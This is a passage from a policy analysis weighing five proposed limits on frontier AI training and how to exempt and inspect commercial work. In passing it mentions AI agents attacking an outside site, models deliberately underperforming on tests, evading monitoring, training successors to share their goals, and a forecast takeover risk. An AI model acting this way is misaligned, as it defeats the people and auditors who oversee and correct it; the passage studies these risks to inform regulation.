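A unilateral limit also uses up the country's lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the present lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted.

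These estimates disagree less than they seem to. A lead of six months usually means that Chinese models now match American models from six months ago. If Chinese firms kept improving at the American pace after a halt, they would catch up in six months. If they progressed at a fraction r of that pace,

catch-up time = lead ÷ r

so at half the American pace a six-month lead would last a year, and the full range of four to eight months would become eight to sixteen.

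The AI Futures Project expects Chinese progress to slow if American firms halt, because much of it comes from American work. Chinese laboratories use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and algorithms discovered in the United States. This copying shortens the American lead while American firms keep advancing, but a halt would leave Chinese firms with less new work to copy. The slowdown would be gradual because Chinese firms could keep distilling the American models already on sale. They might close much of the gap quickly and then find it harder to move ahead.

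It is uncertain how much of China's progress depends on copying. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier through smuggled chips, foreign data centers and thousands of fake accounts that collect answers from American models. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total computing capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it sells the models its rivals are copying and has lobbied for stricter controls. If Chinese firms are better at original research than Anthropic suggests, r is closer to 1 and the MIRI estimate is more accurate.

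A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal the leader's models. The AI Futures Project notes that American firms cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a faster race might give China superhuman AI soon after the United States has it. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead later. It adds that the United States could start training again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. That would limit what the United States could lose from a unilateral halt, provided American intelligence noticed the threat in time and the firms could restart large runs within weeks.

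### China's commercial stake

China would also have commercial losses. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, China's "AI Plus" program aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services, and Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Much of the program aims to spread the use of AI, and a limit on new training runs would leave that work largely intact. China might therefore lose less current output than the United States, where more of the investment depends on hopes for the next model. But if the Chinese government expects to overtake the United States, it would also be giving up that prospect.

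The form of a shared limit determines whether the leading country keeps its lead. If both countries stopped improving their best models on the same day, the American advantage would last as long as China refrained from copying. But under a common ceiling on the size of training runs, the country behind could keep training until it reached the ceiling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". They consider this acceptable for the sake of avoiding superintelligence, but it means that the common argument that a shared limit preserves everyone's relative position does not hold for every kind of limit. A shared limit does still protect the United States from being overtaken.

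### Would states accept the loss?

The nuclear powers that signed test bans gave up little besides military knowledge. After its last test in 1992, the United States maintained its warheads with simulations and laboratory experiments, which cost money but had no effect on what American companies could sell. A training limit would also hurt a leading state militarily. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that American military, intelligence, economic and scientific leadership may all depend on winning at the AI frontier. But a training limit would also cause commercial losses, which would draw investors, construction workers and anyone whose pension is invested in technology shares into the debate.

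Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that states will accept a training limit. He quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and thinks China is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to reduce the American lead. Commercial value strengthens the temptation to keep training. A state that secretly trained a better model could use it throughout its economy, whereas a state that cheated on a test ban gained data about a bomb it hoped never to use. Selling the model openly, however, might reveal the violation.

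Governments sometimes put security ahead of revenue. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in 2025 a new licensing rule left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell there. In June 2026, Goldstein reports, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. But these measures are meant to widen or protect the American lead, and a training limit would put that lead at risk. They show that Washington will impose losses on its own firms, but not whether it would do so for a limit that also binds the country.

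The 2020 pandemic is closer in that respect. Governments closed large parts of their economies, and American output fell by about 2 percent that year, partly because of the closures and partly because people stayed home anyway. On the illustrative figures above, a training limit would directly cost much less in its first year. But hospitals were already filling up in 2020, so few people doubted the danger. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the risk from superintelligence, but they concede that the political will does not exist yet.

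### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without describing any, while the Chinese account included a call to keep AI "always under human control".

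The most specific result concerned weapons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements from the talks. Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on training, a way to verify compliance with one, or any measure that would cost its companies sales.

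The one concrete promise was about military decisions, where restraint costs industry almost nothing. That fits the commercial argument, but it fits equally well with talks that had only just begun, since new negotiations usually start with principles that are easy to accept. By early 1963, after more than four years of negotiation, American and Soviet diplomats were arguing over the number of inspections, whereas the United States and China have not yet said publicly what an inspector of AI training would look for.

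## Choosing a limit that lets existing products stay on sale

Limits on AI training can restrict different parts of a firm's business, which affects what an inspector would look for and how much the firm would lose. A firm trains a model, sells access to it, and uses it to help researchers build the next one. A government could cap the size of training runs, reserve a share of the firm's chips for customers, keep new models out of research for a time, or set a ceiling on capability or on risk. Firms could in principle keep selling their existing models under any of these five limits, but what they could sell later would vary greatly depending on the limit.

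### A cap on the size of training runs

In the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set a compute cap that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Models trained before the treaty could stay in use whatever their size, so firms could keep selling access to them. The draft would also allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

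The cap is low by present standards. By the rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens needs 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took about four and five times the cap. Firms usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A model near that figure took about a hundred times the cap, and its maker could not legally train another with as much compute.

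The old models would go out of date. A search tool can supply recent news, but it can't teach a model to handle unfamiliar kinds of work or repair a weakness that hackers have found. Drafters would have to decide whether a firm may retrain an old model for such purposes. A cap on all the computation that has ever gone into a model would rule out even a small update to a large one, while a cap on each update would let a firm keep improving an old model through a series of permitted runs.

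Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes C FLOP today would then fit under a cap of K after

years = ln(C ÷ K) ÷ ln 3

For DeepSeek-R1 this comes to about 15 months, and for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP to just over four years. A single invention can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, and inspectors would check that the monitored runs used only approved methods.

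That research ban may cost a firm more than the cap. Without the ban, the firm could release better small models every year as new products. Each would also be a sign that the cap was failing, because capability would be rising while training runs stayed the same size. McCandlish says that much of the recent gain in capability came from algorithms. He also warns that an oversight threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some capable models, and says that such a threshold left out the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers, though it would trigger oversight, not a ban.

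A cap can also miss computation that happens outside the main training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of computation to generate artificial training data and to distill large models into small ones, and the rules often don't count it. The MIRI draft protects existing revenue by letting existing large models stay on sale, but developers could get around the cap by distilling those models into small new ones.

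Inspectors would have to look for fairly small installations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. About 20,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five months, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 200 chips over the same period, which would cost some $6 million at the draft's price of $500,000 for 16. This is why Scher and colleagues want to monitor any group of more than 16. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter worries that the low figures for Claude undermine agreements that rely on watching large clusters. The concern is reasonable, although McCandlish said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute.

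Governments that leave old models on sale also assume that those models are safe. Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe in use or do much of the work of AI research. The second condition may no longer be far off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

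### A minimum share of computing power for customers

The AI Futures Project would instead regulate how a firm divides its computing power. It proposes an inference floor, a rule that a firm must use a minimum share of that power to run models for outside customers. It suggests 70 percent for this external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that the firm publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. A firm could sell every model it has, plus any new one it managed to train with that 5 percent.

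Suppose a firm now uses 40 percent of its computing power for customers and 60 percent for capabilities research. Under the floor,

capacity for customers: 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 times as much

capabilities research: 60 ÷ 5 = 12 times less

So the firm could serve three quarters more requests while its capabilities research fell to a twelfth of its previous level. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also yield insights into capabilities, equivalent to about another 5 percent of the firm's computing power, so the effective level would fall only to a sixth. Because the rule fixes shares of computing power rather than amounts, capabilities research could grow again as the firm bought more chips. If the firm's total computing power doubled every year, 5 percent of the new total would equal the old 60 percent after about three and a half years.

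The extra capacity brings in money only if customers want it, and to sell more the firm may have to cut its price. If a price cut of 1 percent raises use by ε percent, selling 1.75 times as much changes revenue by a factor of

1.75^(1 − 1/ε)

| How customers respond | Price needed to sell all the capacity | Revenue from customers |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 percent price cut raises use by 0.5 percent | 67 percent lower | 43 percent lower |
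| A 1 percent price cut raises use by 1 percent | 43 percent lower | unchanged |
| A 1 percent price cut raises use by 2 percent | 24 percent lower | 32 percent higher |
| Customers are already waiting for capacity | unchanged | 75 percent higher |

In the autumn of 2026, the last row was closest to reality because OpenAI and Anthropic were both short of chips. But that shortage might disappear if every leading firm switched its research chips to serving customers in the same month. A firm would then have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

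Old models also lose value over time. If the firm sells all its new capacity at today's price, and that price then falls by 5 percent a month, its revenue returns to its starting level after eleven months. At 2 percent a month this takes more than two years, and at 10 percent about five months. The rate depends mainly on which other firms the floor binds. Prices would fall more slowly if it bound every competitor, because customers would have few better models to switch to. If it bound only American firms, Chinese models might catch up in about a year on the AI Futures Project's estimate, and some of them are free to download. After that, a firm could charge little more for the same capability than the cost of running it.

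The floor has odd side effects. If the shares apply only to chips in use, a firm may run one chip on capabilities research for every 14 that serve outsiders. A firm with too few paying customers could do more capabilities research by giving inference away. It could also pay an outside company to generate training data with the firm's models and return it, which would look like ordinary customer use. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid firms to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. This would close the loophole, but firms would also lose feedback that helps them improve their products.

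Requiring publication is meant to discourage firms from using the safety share for capabilities research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, since much work serves both. But a firm that used the share to improve its models would pay the whole cost of the research, and its competitors could use the published results. Firms could withhold some details, such as a model's design. The project would start the share at about 5 percent and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

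Auditors with employee-level access would check the shares. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how the company allocates its computing power, so firms evidently keep such records. Outside evaluators would still need to confirm that the customers were real. The project also proposes that the government measure the capability of unreleased models. If those models improved faster than expected, either the floor would be too low or someone would be evading it.

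A floor of 100 percent would amount to a pause. The firm in the example could offer customers two and a half times as much capacity as it does now, but it would have to leave unsold computing power idle and could not train any models. Checking compliance would be simpler because there would be no research share to dispute. Engineers could still find ways to run old models more efficiently, and firms might stockpile training data before the rule took effect. The AI Futures Project sees this version as a stopgap until a more flexible rule is ready.

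### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period restricts one internal use of a new model without limiting training or sales. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month wait for any AI system used in AI research.

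A firm would lose almost no current revenue, because it could sell a new model from the day it was ready. The public might even get a model before the firm's own researchers could use it, a reversal of the usual order that the AI Futures Project thinks would help society adapt. What the firm loses is some speed in developing the next model. Its researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so if research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days delays the next model by

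w × (1 − 1/k) days

If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets research back about 2 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. A nine-month wait would slow research more than its length suggests, because firms release new models more often than that and researchers would always be working with an assistant several versions behind.

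In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control and that no progress happens during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. That estimate is too high, because older models would continue the research during the waits. With a 20 percent speedup per generation, the total gain is 14 days.

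METR's finding gives a rough upper bound on how much the rule would slow progress today. If AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, a ban on all such help would roughly halve the pace, and a rule that permits older models would slow it less. The rule's effect would grow as AI took over more of the research. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can accept the rule, expecting it to have little effect on them.

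Anthropic's wait is 14 days, compared with 60 to 90 in Amodei's proposal. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström objects that a company at risk of destroying the world should not wait for its rivals before slowing down. On the formula above, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back two to six weeks with each new model. If no other company waited that long, Anthropic could lose a lead of a few months within a few generations.

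Auditors would have to decide which activities count as improving a future model. Amodei describes a spectrum that runs from making the arithmetic on chips more efficient to a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. The AI Futures Project believes auditors could learn to classify such work with practice, but negotiators had the same trouble defining a peaceful nuclear explosion. Anthropic's own promise covers only Anthropic, so a rival with access to the new model could use it for research in the meantime. A law could forbid that too, but someone would have to monitor what customers did. A violation would leave traces in the firm's records of which model worked on which task. If the rule was too weak, new models would keep arriving at the same intervals as before.

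### A ceiling on how well a model predicts text

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models become, and to raise each limit only once they have adequate safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such a ceiling needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is usually reported as a logarithm:

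log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, and n is the number of tokens in the test. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it 47 percent.

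If governments or companies set the limit beyond today's best score, every existing product stays on sale. Firms can also refine the models behind those products, make them cheaper and build applications on them. But they go without models with better pretraining until they can show the required safeguards.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures. He also published his company's figures in reply. He agrees that pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, is an excellent research tool. Researchers can use it, for example, to forecast before the later stages of training how strong a model will be. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

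His main objection is that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his examples. GPT-4o and o1, an early model trained to reason at length, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

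Kaplan also argues that firms could easily cheat by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss figure without making the model less useful. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives that letter a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would lead firms to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what their users intend. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also argues firms could use their time under the limit to find better training methods.

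History supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and hardly anything else that OpenAI sold before 2026. Customers would barely have noticed the limit, and it would hardly have slowed the company down. Since then pretraining has improved quickly again, so the same limit would matter more today.

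Ivanov has estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line predicting capability from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best public models overall. The limit would therefore leave 52 percent of the pace of progress, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The share might be higher if the limit led firms to work harder on reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, but if it does, firms could still offer steadily better products, which is the limit's chief weakness for anyone who wants to stop AI from becoming more capable.

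An outsider with access to the model and a secret collection of text can compute perplexity in an afternoon. Comparing firms is harder because, as Mowshowitz points out, the figure changes with how a firm splits text into tokens and what data it trains on. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who still calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Another member of METR thinks a perplexity limit is much better than a compute cap, because so much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

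Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If these kept rising while the loss stayed flat, that would show the perplexity limit was failing. They might also be harder to fake. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could expose a firm that deliberately made its model underperform, for instance by training the model a little more on the tested tasks and checking whether its scores jumped.

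### A ceiling on risk

The limits discussed so far apply to proxies for danger, but the AI Futures Project considers it ideal to limit the danger itself. Several outside organizations would get employee-level access to each frontier firm and estimate the chance that its operations over the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The firm would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a threshold.

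The project's example is 1 percent per firm per month. It assumes that, without any limit, AI would go from fully automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. It hopes to reduce that to about 40 percent. If three firms each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The project admits that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American regulators allow an aircraft one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A monthly threshold also doesn't cap the total risk, which depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the limit slowed progress so that this period lasted three years, and the firms stayed at 1 percent a month throughout, the total would rise to 66 percent. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as the period grew longer.

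This limit is commercially attractive because a firm could train and sell anything it could show to be safe enough. The firm might choose a less efficient method that is easier to monitor, because the lower risk would let it keep working. But this is also the only one of the five limits that could force a firm to withdraw an existing product. That might happen if assessors found that a model was trying to train its successor to share its goals. Investors and customers would find this possibility hard to plan for, even if no product was ever withdrawn.

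No instrument measures the risk of a takeover, so outsiders could not easily check the assessors' estimates. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing reports on AI companies contain no numerical risk estimates. It also warns that firms would press assessors for low figures, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A government can't wait for a catastrophe to check the estimates, but it could test assessors' forecasts of smaller events. If they gave a 2 percent chance that some firm's agents would break into an outside system in a given year, and this happened three times, their estimates of worse events would deserve little trust. Large disagreements among assessors would also suggest that the estimates were unreliable.

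### A ban that might reach today's products

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation of business, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

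The bill is named for a technology that nobody sells, so the dispute is about its list of precursor traits. A model can have one of these traits without being superintelligent, and a trait that sounds like a distant warning sign one year may describe an ordinary product the next. If courts read the list broadly, the firm in the earlier worked example would lose all of its $5 billion in monthly revenue, not just the growth it expected from better models. A clause exempting models already on the market would greatly reduce that loss, but any dangers those models pose would remain, which a supporter of the bill might not accept.

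In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Much like a permanent waiting period, it would let firms sell their models but not use them to develop new ones. Its cost would depend on where Congress drew the line along Amodei's spectrum, because firms have for years used AI for routine tasks such as writing code that filters data.

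### The five limits compared

The table is based on a shared limit at the levels discussed above, which exempts existing models from the compute cap and sets the perplexity limit beyond today's best score.

| Limit | Revenue spared | Future products lost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with limits on algorithm research | Sales of existing models, falling as they age | Nearly all stronger general-purpose models | Easy for large sites, hard for 200 chips or secret research |
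| Inference floor of 70 percent | Sales of existing models, with up to 75 percent more capacity in the example | Most new models arrive much later | Moderate, with auditors inside firms to confirm that customers are real |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Nearly all, including sales of new models | Few, but each arrives days or weeks later | Hard, because auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
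| Perplexity limit | All current sales, and perhaps half of future improvement | Models with better pretraining, until safeguards are ready | Easy to measure, but also easy to distort |
| Risk threshold of 1 percent a month | Probably most, but assessors could halt sales of an existing model | Only those judged too dangerous, which firms cannot predict | Hardest, because nobody can observe the risk directly |

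## Writing exemptions for commercial training and checking their use

Some products cannot improve without new training. A driving system has to learn from the roads it handled badly, and a model that predicts how proteins behave has to learn from new experiments. A limit that stops most training therefore needs exemptions to spare these businesses, and someone has to check that firms use the exemptions as intended.

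### The exemptions in the MIRI draft

*Article IV* of the MIRI draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, the later stages that refine an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. The post-training cap allows a model with 100 billion parameters to be trained on about 170 billion more tokens, so firms could still update their old models substantially.

The treaty's agency could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities. The agency's Director-General would have to judge the activity safe in the form proposed, and two-thirds of the Executive Council would have to vote for the exemption. An exemption could permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. It could also create a presumption that the agency will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which otherwise need individual review.

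For that review, the state must hand over all the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data before a run begins. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. During training, the agency can request copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. A firm that updates its product every few weeks might value a presumption of approval more than permission for a larger run.

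Scher and colleagues make the United States and China the council's only initial members. A two-thirds vote would therefore require both, so either country could block an exemption for an industry in which the other leads. If a third country joined, any two members could outvote the other. While there are only two members, exemptions are most likely for products that firms in both countries want to sell.

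Self-driving vehicles do well on the three questions from the history of peaceful nuclear explosions: whether outsiders can tell the permitted act from the forbidden one, whether the permitted act yields the forbidden benefit, and what the parties lose by closing the exemption. An inspector can see that the data are road footage and that the model's output is steering and braking. A model trained only on such data would be of little use for AI research. Closing the exemption would delay safer cars, and about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. The case is weaker when developers start from a general model, as they sometimes do. Waymo, for example, built its 2024 research system EMMA on Google's general-purpose Gemini. The exemption should therefore cover the additional training on driving data, but not the training of a new general model to build on.

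Medical technology is a much broader category. AlphaFold, the protein model, took well under 10²² FLOP and would need no permission. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. That took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the cap. An inspector could easily recognize its data as DNA. But drug companies also want models that read papers, plan experiments and interpret the results, and such a model is a general research assistant even if it is sold for medical use. It might do a lot to advance superintelligence, whereas a DNA model would do little. DNA models can also be misused. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data to make misuse harder, and the Director-General would have to consider that risk too.

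Safety evaluations are the hardest of the three to tell apart from forbidden work. Testers sometimes train a model further to find the limits of its abilities, and training that reveals a dangerous ability may also strengthen it. An outsider would see the same computation whether the testers meant to measure the ability or use it. But governments need these tests to tell whether the old models still on sale are safe. The agency could reduce the risk by requiring testers to work at its site and delete the retrained copy afterward.

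### Safety and security work during a waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day wait has a different kind of exemption. During the wait, the company will not apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", in the wording Häggström quotes, but Parekh reports that it can still use the model for safety and security work. Reuters adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, which would make this exemption more important.

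The case for exempting security work is strong. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models did much of the searching. If the company could not use its best model for this work for 90 days, thieves would keep trying to steal the model and would have a better chance of succeeding. An auditor could also distinguish most of this work from capabilities research, because searching a firm's software for security flaws leaves different records from designing a training method.

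Safety research is harder to separate from commercial work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train models from people's judgments, hoping to get AI to do what people want. The technique later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so even sincere safety research can yield the commercial benefit that the wait is supposed to delay.

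The AI Futures Project would like the waiting period it proposes to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. As an alternative, it suggests allowing safety research only on the share of computing power whose results the firm must publish, so that an auditor would rarely have to judge what the research was for.

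A loose exemption could cancel much of the wait's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposed law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A firm could avoid the wait by making many improvements that are not significant individually.

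### Why purpose fails as a test

Suppose a firm applies for an exemption to train a programming assistant. It has customers waiting and no plan to build superintelligence, so an inspector who judged the run by the firm's intentions would approve it. But the programming ability the customers are paying for is also what the limit is supposed to hold back, because the finished model can write software for AI experiments as well as for banks. The firm's engineers will also have learned how to train a better model.

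The central difficulty with exempting commercial training is that a general-purpose model trained for sale is also a step toward a more capable model, whatever its maker intends. Peaceful nuclear explosions raised a milder version of this problem. The 1976 treaty could exclude developmental testing because engineers didn't need to improve the explosive to dig a canal. At the frontier of AI, however, each new product is a more capable model.

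Drafters could base the rule on effects instead of aims. Amodei's proposed law does this by forbidding the use of a new model "to enhance" later ones, while Anthropic's promise covers research "aimed at" doing so. A rule about effects is harder to evade by claiming a different aim. It is also much broader, because better accounting software or faster hiring might speed up the next model's development a little. Auditors would need a threshold for how much help counts, and there is no agreed way to measure that help.

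### Size, narrowness and later use

A limit could exempt training based on the size of the run, how narrow the resulting system is, or how people later use that system, rather than on the purpose of the training.

Size is the easiest property of a training run to observe because large runs require many chips and a lot of electricity. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop Evo 2 while permitting a general assistant just below the limit. Better algorithms would also make assistants trained under the limit more capable every year. Size therefore works well for deciding which runs need review, but poorly for deciding which of them deserve an exemption.

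An exemption for narrow models would match the danger better. An agency could examine the training data and test the finished model on tasks outside its field, so a driving model that could also write software would fail. The main commercial drawback is that firms earn most of their AI revenue from general-purpose models, which would not qualify. Drafters would also need to list the permitted fields, because a narrow model can still be dangerous. For example, a model that only writes software for AI research is close to what the limit is meant to prevent.

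A rule that restricted only how models are used after training would interfere least with commerce. Firms could train and sell any model, but they could not use it for forbidden work such as building its successor. Auditors would have to monitor each model for as long as it ran, including on customers' accounts, and a firm could switch from permitted to forbidden use in an afternoon. A state that left such an agreement would also already have a powerful model, whereas a state that left an agreement based on size or narrowness would still have to train one, which could take months on a visible cluster.

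The three tests work better together. Size can determine which runs need an exemption, and narrowness can determine which of those runs get one. Restrictions on use can then apply to the finished model. The MIRI draft comes close to this approach because it starts with a size limit and names specific fields for exemption.

Permitted commercial work could still help forbidden development. Sales pay for chips, customers' requests show where a model fails, and one model's answers can be used to train another. To address the last two, the AI Futures Project proposes bans on training on customer data and buying AI-generated data. The project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce its rules on computing power if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer to have auditors as well. These measures would not prevent a firm from saving its profits and buying chips for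 when the limit ended.

### Checking a building that serves both

Exemptions make inspection more intrusive. If a treaty bans every run above some size, a monitor only has to show that one took place. Once some large runs are legal, the monitor has to judge each of them. Suppose firms carry out 200 exempt runs a year and two of them are disguised violations. A test that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs would give

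true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

About five in six alarms would therefore lead inspectors into an honest firm, where they might see its trade secrets.

States also have military secrets to protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers either side's security. If assurance requires more transparency than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

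A computing cluster that serves customers, military agencies and exempt training would raise the same problem. Daley points out that even summary data can be revealing. Certificates that each training run stayed within the rules would show how often a laboratory conducts experiments, and records of chip failures would show how reliable a country's computing base is. An adversary could combine these records with satellite images, hiring and publications, or store them until better AI could extract more from them.

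Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from all other information, so that nobody has to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. The inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Before a treaty adopted such a system, a technical body would test how much information leaked when inspectors asked many questions and combined the answers with other data. Researchers have limited disclosure in six small verification tasks, but Daley says it remains conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

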